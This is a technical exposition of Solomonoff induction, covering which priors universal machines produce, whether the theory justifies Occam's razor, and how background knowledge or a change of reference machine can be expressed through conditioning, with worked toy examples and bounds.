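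Many forbidden weightings give priors that no machine produces, although some might still give the prior of a machine, because one prior can have many weightings. A counting argument shows this. A prior can combine 90 per cent of a Solomonoff prior with a weight of t on "only zeros" and 0.1 − t on "only ones". Each t between 0 and 0.1 gives a different probability that the first symbol is 0, so there are uncountably many of these priors. There are only countably many machines, so nearly all of these priors come from no machine.

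A universal machine also cannot express certainty that a sequence will continue. Wood and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the output stops after a string x of n bits. They use a short instruction q that makes U read a description of the number n, run the rest of the input as a program, and stop once n bits have come out. Let p be any program whose output begins with x. If U reads q, then the shortest description of n, then p, it prints x and nothing more. This input is longer than p by K(n) bits plus the length of q. Since this holds for every such p,

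(M_U(x) − M_U(x0) − M_U(x1)) / M_U(x) ≥ c × 2^(-K(n)),

where c is 2^(-length of q). The left side is the probability that the output stops at x, given that it has got that far. The right side gets small for long strings but never reaches zero.

Some semimeasures that dominate every hypothesis violate this bound, so the dominating semimeasures form a strictly larger class than the Solomonoff priors. Wood and colleagues construct a counterexample from any lower semicomputable semimeasure D that dominates all the others. Their new semimeasure gives the strings 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, and gives every longer string half its probability under D. It is never less than half of D, so it also dominates every hypothesis. But its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, so a first symbol is certain to come, which the bound rules out for every universal machine.

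Sterkenburg notes that a dominant semimeasure can agree with the fair coin on all strings up to some chosen length. Someone who is sure that at least a thousand symbols will arrive can therefore have a prior that dominates every hypothesis but that no universal machine produces. Rescaling a Solomonoff prior after each symbol would restore the missing probability, but no program could approximate the result from below.

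The convergence theorems also apply to the larger class, because their proofs use only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff priors help with prediction.

### Replacing the coin flips

Solomonoff supported the use of fair coin flips with two principles. He connected the equal probabilities of same-length programs with the principle of indifference, which is that we should treat possibilities alike unless we have a reason to distinguish them. He connected the preference for short programs with Occam's razor, which is that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

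Sterkenburg proves that other random inputs yield the same class of priors. The input may come from any computable probability distribution that is continuous, meaning that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. Each of the machines' code words must also have positive probability under this distribution.

If a machine has the code words 0 and 1111111, fair coin flips give the short one a weight of 1/2 and the long one a weight of 1/128. A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9 gives the short one a weight of 0.1 and the long one a weight of about 0.48.

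A bias need not restrict the available priors, because a machine can convert biased flips into fair ones. It can read the flips in pairs, treat 01 as 0 and 10 as 1, and ignore 00 and 11. It can then run any program on the resulting fair flips. Sterkenburg's proof covers all continuous computable distributions, including those without such a simple conversion. In the other direction, a machine that receives biased input after a code word may produce a different hypothesis than it would from fair flips, but Sterkenburg shows that the machines on the list together still produce every hypothesis.

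Sterkenburg concludes that the link to indifference and to short programs comes from one way of writing the priors down. This is right about the class of priors as a whole, but for a given machine with fair flips, a shorter code word still means a higher weight, and matching that machine's prior with biased flips generally requires a different machine. Anyone with reasons to choose a particular machine and fair flips could keep the link, but those reasons would have to come from outside the mathematics.

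### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* relates the high probability of strings with short programs to Occam's razor. Since Solomonoff predictors also converge to the truth, the theory seems to show that a preference for simplicity leads to true predictions. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) sets out this argument and uses Wood and colleagues' theorem to restate it. Here **effective** means lower semicomputable.

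| | In terms of simplicity | In terms of mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Solomonoff predictors prefer simple sequences. | Solomonoff predictors assume an effective source. |
| Premise | They are reliable in essentially every case. | They are reliable if the source is effective. |
| Conclusion | Predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case. | Predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. |

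The translated conclusion is an instance of a general fact about Bayesian mixtures. For example, a mixture over all coins whose chance of heads is a fraction converges to the truth if one of those coins produces the data, whether or not the mixture gives simpler fractions more weight. Sterkenburg's 2018 thesis adds that reliability does not require a preference for short programs, because the dominant semimeasures outside Solomonoff's class are just as reliable.

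In 2016, Sterkenburg still thought effectiveness was promising as a limit on the methods people can design. If every possible method is effective, a Solomonoff predictor will eventually do as well as any of them. Sterkenburg is more sceptical in the 2026 chapter, because a Solomonoff predictor is not itself effective. A program can approximate M_U(x) from below, but Sterkenburg shows that no program can do this for the prediction M_U(x1)/M_U(x).

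If it were true, a program could print ones until it confirmed that the predicted probability of another 1 was above one half, then print a 0 and start again. It would always reach this confirmation, because otherwise it would print ones forever, and the predictor converges on any computable sequence that ends that way. The predictor would therefore be wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, which contradicts its convergence on all such sequences.

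The 2026 chapter also attributes the predictors' reliability to dominance and gives simplicity no further role in explaining it. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives probable sequences short descriptions, so every predictor assigns higher probability to sequences that are simpler in some code. Advice to favour simple hypotheses therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies which codes count.

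Sterkenburg applies this to work on neural networks by Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and colleagues. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), they found that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression method can shorten. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and consider the philosophical question open. Sterkenburg thinks the finding identifies a particular bias, and that we still have to work out which data it suits.

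Defenders can answer that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. In *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, an online discussion of Sterkenburg's 2016 paper, one participant points out that the total weight of all hypotheses of complexity n must tend to zero as n grows, because all the weights together sum to at most 1. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1000, at most 999 others can have an equal or higher weight, so all but finitely many complex hypotheses must have lower weights. The argument is valid, but it holds for every prior over an infinite list and for any measure of complexity with whole-number values. As the participant acknowledges, it also allows particular complex hypotheses to have high weights. For example, a machine that gives half its weight to "ten zeros, then ones" still meets this constraint.

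A more specific reply is that compressibility by a universal machine is a natural measure of simplicity. Any usable code needs a decoding algorithm, and a universal machine can run all such algorithms, so it can compress whatever they can, up to a constant. Sterkenburg finds some appeal in this but objects that the constant can make any particular finite string simple or complex. Restricting the choice of machine to a few natural ones would reduce the problem, but the argument for Occam's razor would then need a proof that those machines predict more reliably than the others. The convergence theorem doesn't provide one, because it applies equally to all of them.

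Hutter gives a separate defence in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). It assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in any of those that fit our observations. From this, Hutter proves that the theory chosen by Occam's razor is the one most likely to predict correctly. Counting programs suggests why. Of all programs of length L, a fraction 2^(-k) begin with a given k-bit theory, because their other bits can be anything, so shorter theories account for more programs. Hutter stresses that the sampling assumption has no built-in bias towards simple theories and that the result depends little on the sampling being uniform. The result still depends on the machine, which determines which universe each program describes. On a machine with a one-bit code word for "ten zeros, then ones", half of all programs describe that universe.

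In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter write that two people who interpret Occam's razor in the same way may still draw different conclusions from the same phenomenon because their histories differ. A hypothesis has to fit everything a person has experienced, as well as the results of the latest experiment. On this view, two people could share a reference machine and still reasonably disagree about which explanation is simplest.

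## Can background knowledge always be built into the machine?

A theorem of Wood and colleagues implies that a designer can build background knowledge into a machine whenever that knowledge turns the prior into another universal mixture. Whether it does depends on the form of the knowledge, which may be a text to consult, a record of earlier data from the same sequence, or a general fact about the sequence, such as that every second symbol is a 1. A machine can reproduce the effect of a text exactly. For earlier data, it can reproduce every prediction except the first, which is too small by a fixed factor. No universal machine's prior can assign probability 1 to a general fact like the one about second symbols, although some come close.

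### A text to consult

Hutter suggests writing the background string b on an extra input tape of U. Programs may read b or ignore it, and they don't have to reproduce it. Each code word now stands for a machine that can read both the random program and b. **Side-tape conditioning** means using M_U(x;b), the probability that U's output begins with x when b is on the extra tape.

Conditioning on background knowledge b changes Hutter's weight for a hypothesis H from 2^(-K(H)) to 2^(-K(H|b)). If b contains a million-bit image, the weight of the hypothesis that a sequence repeats that image rises from about 2^(-1,000,000) to perhaps 2^(-20).

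A text b can raise a weight by at most about K(b) bits, because a program that isn't given b can first produce it and then use it. The first million digits of pi therefore help very little, since a short program can print them.

A text can lower a weight only by a constant factor, because programs may ignore the tape. Hutter concludes that "extra knowledge never misguides". The remark refers to his bound on the expected total error, which is K(H) × ln 2 without the text and K(H|b) × ln 2 with it. A similar guarantee holds for every sequence. If c is the length of the code word for "ignore b and act as the ordinary U", then

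M_U(x;b) ≥ 2^(-c) × M_U(x).

Consulting b therefore adds at most c bits to someone's total loss, even if everything in b is false. But b can still make a single prediction much worse. Suppose c is 1, so the ordinary prior keeps half the weight, and that prior treats the data as fair coin flips. The other half goes to a table in b that predicts one symbol a day, correctly for 100 days and wrongly on day 101. Over the first 100 days, a person with the table loses 1 bit and a person without it loses 100. On day 101, the person with the table loses about 101 bits and the person without it loses 1, which brings the totals to 102 and 101.

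A universal machine can reproduce side-tape conditioning exactly. Let V be a machine with b written into its own instructions, which runs U on the random program and supplies b whenever U reads the extra tape. Once b is fixed, each two-input machine on U's list becomes an ordinary monotone machine. Every monotone machine appears among them, because a two-input machine may ignore its second input. V therefore meets Wood and colleagues' definition of a universal machine, with the same code words as U, and

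M_V(x) = M_U(x;b) for every x.

For self-delimiting programs, the same construction turns K(H|b) into the ordinary complexity of H on a machine V that has b built in. U needs a code word of about K(b) bits to simulate V, because the code word has to describe b, while V can simulate U with c bits.

*Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) constructs a similar prior for complete strings instead of the beginnings of sequences. It lists all lower semicomputable functions of two strings and adjusts any whose values, for a fixed second string, sum to more than 1. A weighted sum of the functions on the adjusted list dominates each of them, and a program can approximate the sum from below for all pairs of strings. A program can also approximate M_U(x;b) from below for every x and b by running all programs with b on the extra tape.

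### Earlier data

Hutter's other suggestion is to put b at the start of the sequence. **Prefix conditioning** treats b as the first n symbols observed and x as what comes next:

M_U(x|b) = M_U(bx)/M_U(b).

*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) offers the same two options, and still names the incorporation of prior knowledge among the issues that need further progress.

Under prefix conditioning, a hypothesis gains weight only if it predicted b better than the mixture did, whether or not b makes it easier to describe. If b is 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s, the weight of the hypothesis "every symbol is a fair coin flip" falls by a factor of about 2^1000. If the machine instead reads b from a side tape, that weight falls by at most a constant factor.

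The earlier data b can be built into a machine V that runs U on its random input but holds back the first n symbols of output and compares them with b. If they differ, V prints nothing. If they match, V deletes them and prints everything that follows. V never erases a symbol it has printed, so it is a monotone machine.

V is also universal. For any monotone machine T, the machine that prints b and then acts as T is also monotone, so U has a code word for it. After that code word, U prints b followed by T's output, and V removes b, leaving only T's output, so V can imitate every T. The other code words also fit the definition, because running any monotone machine and removing an initial b gives another monotone machine.

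V prints an output that begins with a non-empty string x exactly when U prints one that begins with bx. Hence

M_V(x) = M_U(bx).

After seeing x, V's user assigns probability M_V(x1)/M_V(x) = M_U(bx1)/M_U(bx) to the next symbol being 1. U's user assigns the same probability after seeing b and then x. The two users therefore agree exactly on every prediction after the first new symbol.

Abram Demski stated in 2011 that a universal distribution remains universal after an update, so one can regard the result as a new universal machine, even if nobody has written that machine out. On this view, learning is a search for a better prior. The machine V is an explicit version of Demski's general claim, apart from the factor M_U(b).

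The toy machine from the first section shows how this works when b is 01. As before, we leave out the machines whose code words begin with 111.

| Hypothesis | Code word on U | What V does after this code word | Code word on V | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only zeros | 0 | Prints nothing, because 00 does not match 01 | none | 0 |
| Fair coin | 10 | Copies the input after an initial 01 | 1001 | 1/16 |
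| Alternating | 110 | Removes 01 and prints 0101... | 110 | 1/8 |

The alternating hypothesis now has twice the weight of the fair coin, matching the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 from Bayes' rule. If the first new symbol is 0, V gives a probability of (1/8 + 1/64)/(1/8 + 1/32) = 0.9 that the next is 1, and U gives the same probability after 010. "Only zeros" has lost its short code word, but on the full machine it keeps some weight through "print 01, then zeros forever", a machine whose code word on U begins with 111.

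### The first new symbol

In the example, V gives the first new 0 a probability of 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, while U gives it 5/6 after seeing 01. The ratio of these numbers is M_U(01) = 3/16. In general,

M_V(x) = M_U(b) × M_U(x|b).

Most programs for U don't print b, so V usually prints nothing. With logarithmic loss, V's user therefore loses an extra −log2 M_U(b) bits on the first new symbol. This is about 2.4 bits in the example, and about a million bits if b is a million random bits. Someone who used U from the beginning would have lost the same amount while predicting b.

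Solomonoff's normalisation removes the factor by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum at each step. For V, this changes the probabilities of 0 and 1 from 5/32 and 1/32 to 5/6 and 1/6. Normalising both V's prior and U's conditional prior makes them equal for every string, including strings of one symbol. But a normalised prior gives zero probability to the output ever stopping, so by Wood and colleagues' lower bound on that probability, it isn't the prior of any universal machine.

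A designer who wants an actual machine can instead rescale V's prior, aiming for r × M_U(bx), where r is a rational number slightly smaller than 1/M_U(b). In the example, 1/M_U(01) is 16/3. The probability that the first new bit is 0 is 0.78 with r = 5 and 0.828 with r = 5.3, compared with the target of 0.833.

The rescaled prior is still a universal mixture. Its total probability is below 1, so a designer can build it by giving a small weight to M_V and the remaining weight to a single hypothesis that makes up the difference. Wood and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that a machine with this prior exists. Its probabilities are lower than U's conditional probabilities by the same percentage for every string, and a suitable choice of machine can bring that percentage as close to zero as desired. To find a good r, however, the designer would need an upper bound on M_U(b), and programs provide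 only lower bounds.

### Can a program approximate the conditional prior?

For r to equal 1/M_U(b) exactly, a program would at least have to approximate that number from below, which is impossible for any non-empty b. U can imitate a machine that reads its input until the first 1, runs the i-th computer program if that 1 is in position i, and prints b if the program halts. If someone could compute M_U(b) as accurately as they liked, they could run all of U's programs until the known contributions came too close to M_U(b) to leave room for the i-th program's contribution. If the i-th program had not halted by then, it never would. No general method can settle which programs halt, so nobody can compute M_U(b). Since a program can approximate M_U(b) from below, no program can also approximate it from above, and so none can approximate 1/M_U(b) from below.

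Sterkenburg's argument in the previous section shows that no program can approximate the quotient M_U(bx)/M_U(b) from below for all x and b. M_U(bx) and M_U(b) are both uncomputable, and dividing one by the other does not always cancel this out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove the same result and show that a program can instead produce estimates that converge to the right value but may move up or down on the way. A function with this property is **limit computable**.

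The impossibility result concerns all background strings together, so it leaves open whether a program can approximate the conditional prior for one fixed b. That depends on the machine. Consider a universal machine with these probabilities:

- b followed by 0: 0.4 + t
- b followed by 1: 0.1 + t
- b and nothing more: t

Let t be a small multiple of M(b) + M(b0) + M(b1), where M is an ordinary Solomonoff prior. A program can approximate t from below but can't compute it. This choice also lets the new prior contain M with a positive weight, so that a universal machine produces it. The probability of a 0 after b is

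(0.4 + t)/(0.5 + 3t).

This would be 0.8 with t = 0, and it is about 0.77 with t = 0.01. As a program finds more of t, its estimate falls towards the true value. If another program could approach that value from below, the two together would determine t. So no machine has this conditional prior as its own prior.

Conditioning on a prefix and changing the machine are therefore not always equivalent if "agrees" means equality for every string. Up to a constant factor, though, V always agrees with U given b, and the factor cannot affect any prediction after the first.

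### General facts

The rule that every second symbol is a 1 applies to the whole sequence, including the part nobody has seen. To condition on it, let A be the set of infinite sequences that obey the rule. The new probability of x is the probability that U prints a sequence in A that begins with x, divided by the probability that U prints a sequence in A. The divisor is positive because A contains sequences that programs can print, such as an endless string of ones.

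Conditioning on A multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gives to A, then rescales. The weight of "only zeros" drops to zero, as does the weight of the fair coin, because the coin will eventually produce a 0 in an even position. A hypothesis on which odd symbols are coin flips and even symbols are ones keeps its full weight before rescaling. The string 00 now has probability zero because it has a 0 in an even position.

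No universal machine can reproduce a prior that gives 00 zero probability, because it can imitate a machine that prints 00 and so gives 00 a positive probability. The two priors can't match even up to a constant factor, since every multiple of zero is zero. Conditioning on a prefix b avoids this problem because it rules out only strings that contradict b. Every continuation of b keeps a positive probability, however badly it fits the pattern in b.

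If someone instead writes the sentence "every second symbol is a 1" on a side tape, programs can use the sentence, but their output doesn't have to match it. The prior shifts weight towards hypotheses that are easy to describe with the sentence's help, while still giving some weight to the possibility that the sentence is false.

A designer can come close to certainty by using a machine that runs U and adds a 1 after every symbol that U prints. Call its prior Q, and let a new machine W have the prior

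0.999 × Q + 0.001 × M_U.

W's prior is universal because it contains M_U with a positive weight. If the rule is true, W's user loses at most 0.0014 bits more than someone who predicts with Q. If the rule is false, W's user loses at most about 10 bits more than someone who uses U. In that case, someone who had conditioned on A would have given the data probability zero and could not continue.

W also does nearly as well as exact conditioning when the rule is true. Suppose x obeys the rule. Running U and deleting every second symbol gives the odd symbols of x, so M_U(x) is at most a constant times Q(x). Conditioning on A multiplies the probability of x by at most one over the probability of A. W's user therefore loses at most a constant number of bits more than the person who was certain of A, however long x is.

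Some general facts exclude no finite string but still can't be built into any universal machine. Suppose someone knows only that the sequence never ends. Conditioning on this discards the programs that print finite outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Every finite string keeps a positive probability, but the output can no longer stop, and Wood and colleagues' bound rules this out for a universal machine.

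Leike and Hutter show that this prior can also be much harder to approximate than M_U(x|b). For some universal machines it isn't even limit computable, meaning that no program's estimates settle on the right values. They construct a machine with programs that print a few symbols and then work through an endless list of searches, printing another 0 each time one succeeds. The output is infinite only if every search succeeds. An observer cannot confirm in finite time that they all will, and may not be able to confirm that one will fail. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the same result.

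### Starting afresh after the background text

Knowledge written as a string b can be supplied on a side tape or as earlier data, but the two methods favor different hypotheses. Conditioning on a long prefix may remove most of the weight from a hypothesis that a side tape would not penalize. For example, after a prefix of 1,000 alternating symbols, the hypothesis that every symbol is a fair coin flip has almost no weight left.

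The prediction that the next symbols will be coin flips loses much less weight. The hypothesis "alternate for 1,000 symbols, then flip a fair coin" predicted all of b correctly, so it lost no weight. Describing it takes only the two simple rules and the number 1,000. A similar hypothesis exists for any b and any prediction about what follows.

Define a machine R that works as follows:

1. R reads a self-delimiting program for a number n.
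2. R runs U on the next random bits until U has printed n symbols, and prints those symbols.
3. R stops that run of U, writes the n symbols on a side tape, and starts U again on fresh random bits.

Given the right n, the probability that R prints b in the second step is M_U(b). The probability that its output then continues with x is M_U(x;b), because the new random bits are independent of the old ones. If c is now the length of U's code word for R, then

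M_U(bx) ≥ 2^(-c) × 2^(-K(n)) × M_U(b) × M_U(x;b).

Dividing by M_U(b) gives the restart bound,

M_U(x|b) ≥ 2^(-c) × 2^(-K(n)) × M_U(x;b).

Side-tape programs can ignore b, so M_U(x|b) is also at least a constant times 2^(-K(n)) × M_U(x). Prefix conditioning on b can therefore lower a continuation's probability, relative to the original prior, by at most K(n) bits plus a constant, whatever b contains. This limit matters for whether conditioning can reproduce every change of machine, which is the subject of the next section.

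K(n) grows slowly. Hutter gives an upper bound of log2 n + 2 log2 log n, plus a constant. Without the constant, the bound is about 17 bits for a text of a thousand bits and about 29 for a text of a million. K(n) is lower if n is one of Hutter's "magic" numbers.

This penalty does occur for some texts. Suppose b is a string of n zeros and the next symbol is 1. As in Hutter's example with ones, M_U gives this change a probability of only about 2^(-K(n)), because the probabilities of a first change at different places sum to at most 1. With b on a side tape, there is a separate prior for each n, and each can assign the same weight to "only ones from now on", whatever n is.

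An end marker can reduce the cost to a constant. Suppose that b comes from a collection of texts in which no text is the beginning of another, and that a program can recognise a complete text. For example, each letter could come with an extra bit that shows whether it is the last. R can then run U until it has printed a complete text and start afresh, without being told n. The bound becomes

M_U(x|b) ≥ 2^(-c) × M_U(x;b),

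where c depends on the marking scheme but not on b. The K(n) bits pay for the information about where the background ends and the new data begin, so they disappear when b already contains it.

Nor can side-tape conditioning fall far behind prefix conditioning. A program with b on its side tape can run U and strip off b, as V does, which gives x the probability M_U(bx). This is too small by the factor M_U(b). Let k be −log2 M_U(b), rounded up. A program that also knows k can multiply all the probabilities by 2^(k−1), which restores the missing factor to within a factor of 2 and keeps the total below 1. Describing k takes K(k|b) bits. Hence

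M_U(x;b) ≥ 2^(-d) × 2^(-K(k|b)) × M_U(x|b)

for some constant d and every non-empty x. The copying machine guarantees that k is at most n plus a constant, so K(k|b) is at most about log2 n + 2 log2 log n. For a million-bit text, the two ways of using b therefore give any continuation probabilities that differ by at most about 29 bits in either direction, plus a constant.

### Errors that remain

The restart bound also limits the errors that a predictor will still make after seeing b. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, use essentially the same construction. Suppose that a computable probability distribution P generates the sequence. With b on the side tape, P's predictions for the rest of the sequence have a weight of about 2^(-K(P|b)). Prefix conditioning costs at most K(n) more bits, so for any b and x,

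log2 (P(x|b)/M_U(x|b)) ≤ K(P|b) + K(n) + a constant.

Taking the expected value under P gives the bound on future errors from the second section.

The bound on future errors can also improve the bound on the total error. In Chernov and colleagues' version of the repeated-image example, each symbol is a whole image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours. An image without regularities takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the usual bound on the total error is in the millions. But a single prediction can have an error of at most 2 on the measures they use, so the first image adds at most 2 to the total. All later errors together add at most a constant.

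Chernov and colleagues prove that K(n) cannot be dropped from the bound in general. For any computable distribution that gives every string a positive probability, they construct a computable sequence of past data after which M_U's expected error on the next symbol alone is at least K(n)/3, up to a constant. For a fair coin, the sequence can be all zeros. If the coin has come up 0 a million times by chance, M_U predicts another 0, giving 1 a probability of about 2^(-K(n)), although the true probability is still one half.

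A million zeros are extremely untypical of a fair coin. Chernov and colleagues measure how untypical a string b is by its **randomness deficiency**, log2 (M_U(b)/P(b)). It is large when b has a pattern that makes it much more probable under M_U than under P. For n zeros from a fair coin it is about n, and for typical flips it is small. Their second bound replaces K(n) with the complexity of the randomness deficiency rounded up to a whole number.

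The second bound also needs a stricter version of K(P|b), because ordinary conditional complexity lets a program use the length of b as extra information. If b is n zeros, a short program can count them and describe "n zeros, then ones", even though the zeros give no evidence of a change. In the stricter version, a program that produces P from b must also produce P from every continuation of b. The program can then use n only if b itself marks where the count ends, for instance with a 1 after the zeros.

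Chernov and colleagues illustrate the improvement with an endlessly repeated block of n zeros followed by a 1. After the first block, the length-based bound is K(n) and the new bound is K(K(n)), up to constants. For a typical n near a million, K(n) is between about 20 and 30 bits, and K(K(n)) is under 10. On a sequence that passes every effective test of randomness for P, the new bound does not grow with the length of the past data.

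## Can every change of machine be obtained by conditioning?

Changing from U to any other universal machine V has exactly the same effect as conditioning U's prior on a certain event. U has a code word for V, which is c bits long. If the coin flips that make up U's program happen to begin with this code word, all later flips go to V. Wood and colleagues' definition of a universal machine therefore gives

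M_V(x) = the probability that U prints an output beginning with x, given that its program begins with V's code word.

**Program-prefix conditioning** means fixing the first bits of the random program in this way. The equality holds for every string x, with no constant factors. A random program starts with those bits with probability 2^(-c), so the compiler constant c measures how improbable the condition is. When c is 20, changing to V is equivalent to learning that 20 coins all landed as specified.

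The event concerns the program, but a predictor sees only the output, and many programs can print the same output b. On the toy machine, 01 can come from the program 110, which has probability 1/8, or from 1001, which has probability 1/16. Someone who sees 01 has to average over both, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. In general, M_U(x|b) is the average, over all minimal programs p for b, of the probability that U continues with x after p, where each p has weight 2^(-length of p)/M_U(b).

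Conditioning on observed data therefore averages many program-prefix conditionings. The data cannot identify a single program, so to reproduce V they would have to make this average agree with M_V.

### Can a program destroy universality?

Fixing the start of the program can also produce priors that no universal machine has. If the toy machine's program begins with 0, it outputs zeros forever. After 10 it only copies its input, and after 110 it only prints 01 repeatedly. The machine can still imitate every other machine only if the program begins with 111, so a random program destroys its universality with probability at least 7/8.

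The physicist and statistician Chris Wallace asked how likely a universal machine is to stay universal after reading a random program. Barmpalias and Dowe (2012) study this **universality probability** in *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*. It is the probability that, however many random bits the machine has read, it still acts as a universal machine on the bits that follow. Wallace believed it was always zero. His intuition was that an individual who keeps gathering information will almost surely lose universality eventually.

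Barmpalias and Dowe prove that the universality probability of a universal machine is strictly between 0 and 1. Their theorem is about prefix-free machines, which read a self-delimiting program and halt. The probability cannot be 1 because a universal machine halts on some programs and does nothing more after that.

To show that it cannot be 0, they construct a machine V that starts an ordinary universal machine U after certain launch words:

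- At stage s, the designer goes through the strings of s bits that do not already begin with a launch word. There are at most 2^s of them.
- The designer extends each one to a new launch word of more than 2s + 2 bits. After reading it, V runs U on the bits that follow.
- A random program begins with a given one of these words with a probability below 2^(-(2s+2)), so stage s uses up a probability of less than 2^(-(s+2)). All the stages together use up less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

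More than half of random programs therefore never complete a launch word. At every point in such a program, some continuation can still complete a launch word and start U, so V remains universal. Any other universal machine has a code word for V. If that code word has k bits, the machine's universality probability is at least 2^(-k) × 1/2.

The theorem also holds for the monotone machines used for Solomonoff priors. The launch words can start a monotone U too, so the probability is positive. It is less than 1 because every universal monotone machine has a code word after which it outputs only zeros and can no longer simulate other machines.

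The universality probability depends heavily on the machine. A designer can bring it as close to 1 as desired by using longer launch words, or as close to 0 with other designs. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016), in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, contrast it with the halting probability, the chance that a machine halts on a random program. The exact halting probability of one universal machine is enough to compute that of any other, but the same does not hold for universality probabilities.

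Wallace's conjecture can be true under a weaker definition of universality, which requires only that a machine's shortest programs be at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. Barmpalias and Dowe describe a machine whose first input bit specifies whether the output's length is odd or even. This adds only one bit to each program, so the machine meets the weaker definition. After reading that bit, however, it can output only strings whose length is odd or only strings whose length is even, so it no longer meets the definition.

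The conjecture fails completely if the individual learns by observing output, because for every finite b, the machine that removes an initial b from U's output is universal.

### Teaching one machine to predict like another

Observed data can at least make U almost as good a predictor as V. Let b be a description of V with an end marker. U has a code word for a machine that runs U until it has printed a complete description of this kind, then runs the described machine on fresh random bits. If the code word has e bits, the argument behind the restart bound gives

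M_U(x|b) ≥ 2^(-e) × M_V(x) for every x.

The number e is the same for every V. After reading b, U's user loses at most e bits more than V's user on any later data, even if V's code word on U is a million bits long. Individual predictions can still differ greatly, because most of the weight after b may be on hypotheses other than "the rest of the sequence comes from V".

Examples can shift that weight. Suppose U is the toy machine, and V is the same machine with the code words for "only zeros" and "alternating" swapped. Leaving out the other machines as before, V gives the two-symbol blocks 00, 01, 10 and 11 probabilities of 3/16, 9/16, 1/16 and 1/16. Dividing these by their sum gives 3/14, 9/14, 1/14 and 1/14. Let b be a long sequence of blocks drawn at random with these normalised probabilities. If b is long enough, U then gives 01 a probability of about 9/14, or 0.64, of being the next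 block, which matches V's normalised probability. The order has to be irregular, because if the same 14 blocks repeated in a fixed order, U would come to predict each block with near certainty.

The convergence theorem shows that this works for every V and for blocks of any length m. Hutter's bound on the total error holds for any finite alphabet, so we can treat each block of m bits as one letter.

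1. Let P be V's probabilities for the 2^m possible blocks, divided by their sum. Consider a source that draws one block after another independently from P.
2. If U has a code word of k bits for this source, the expected sum of the squared Hellinger distances between U's block predictions and P is at most k × ln 2.
3. For any tolerance ε, it follows that at least one of the first (k × ln 2)/ε predictions has an expected distance of at most ε. Some particular string of earlier blocks must then give a distance no larger than this average. That string is b.

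The number of blocks is therefore at most about 0.69 × k/ε, where k is roughly the number of bits needed to describe V. If k is 1,000 and ε is 0.0001, about 7 million blocks are enough. For a horizon of 20 symbols, that is 139 million bits, or 17 megabytes. The probabilities that U and V then assign to any event in the next 20 symbols differ by at most 0.01, the square root of ε. If b is chosen by taking a random sample ten times as long and cutting it off after a randomly chosen block, the distance is below ε at least nine times in ten.

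Nobody can compute P exactly, because V's probabilities are uncomputable, but the source can use a close approximation. Its program contains the sum of V's 2^m block probabilities, rounded down to j binary places. The program raises its estimates of the probabilities until their total reaches this sum. The estimates then fall short of the true values by at most 2^(-j) in total. This adds roughly j bits to k, plus a few more to specify m.

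A text that combines both methods can be much shorter. If b begins with an end-marked description of the source, k is only the length of the instruction "read the description and draw blocks from it" and no longer includes the bits needed to describe V. If this instruction takes 100 bits, about 700,000 blocks are enough in the example, instead of 7 million.

The imitation extends only as far as the horizon. In the toy example, after seeing the block 01, V's user becomes more confident in the alternating hypothesis and gives a second 01 a probability of 0.92. U's user has learned from b that the blocks are independent, so still gives it about 0.64. Matching V over four symbols requires blocks of four symbols, and therefore a different b. The tolerance also limits only absolute differences. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion are within 0.01 of each other, but if the event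 happened, the user who gave it the lower probability would lose about 30 bits more.

### The cost of lowering a probability

The **padded machine** shows how much these small probabilities matter. It reads up to N bits of its program. If all N are zeros, it runs U on the rest of the program. As soon as it reads a 1 among them, it prints ones forever. Every machine that has a code word on U has the same code word on the padded machine with N zeros in front, so the padded machine is universal. Writing M_pad for its prior,

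M_pad(x) = 2^(-N) × M_U(x)

for every string x that contains a 0. The padded machine lowers all of these strings by N bits, and nearly all its probability goes to an endless string of ones. With N = 100, its user gives odds of more than 10^30 to 1 against a 0 ever appearing.

This machine takes very few bits to specify. U's code word for it encodes N and a fixed set of instructions, so its length is K(N) plus a constant. For N = 100, K(N) is at most about 12 bits, again up to a constant.

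A text with the same effect on U's prior would have to be far longer. Conditioning on a run of about a million ones, the obvious candidate, typically lowers the probability of a 0 by only 20 to 30 bits. The restart bound implies that a text of n bits can lower a continuation's probability by at most K(n) bits plus a constant, relative to U's original prior.

To lower a string by N bits, the text must therefore have a length n for which K(n) is at least about N. Since K(n) is at most about log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n, n must be at least about

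2^N / N^2.

For N = 100, the text must be about 10^26 bits long, or 16 trillion terabytes. Each further bit of doubt roughly doubles this length, while the code word for the padded machine hardly grows. If the text has an end marker or is on a side tape, no length is enough once N exceeds a constant.

Going the other way takes a single symbol. If the padded machine's user sees a 0, the factor 2^(-N) cancels, so

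M_pad(x|0) = M_U(0x)/M_U(0) = M_U(x|0).

From then on, the user predicts exactly like someone who started with U and also saw a 0. The padded machine's user incurs N bits more log loss on that 0 than U's user does.

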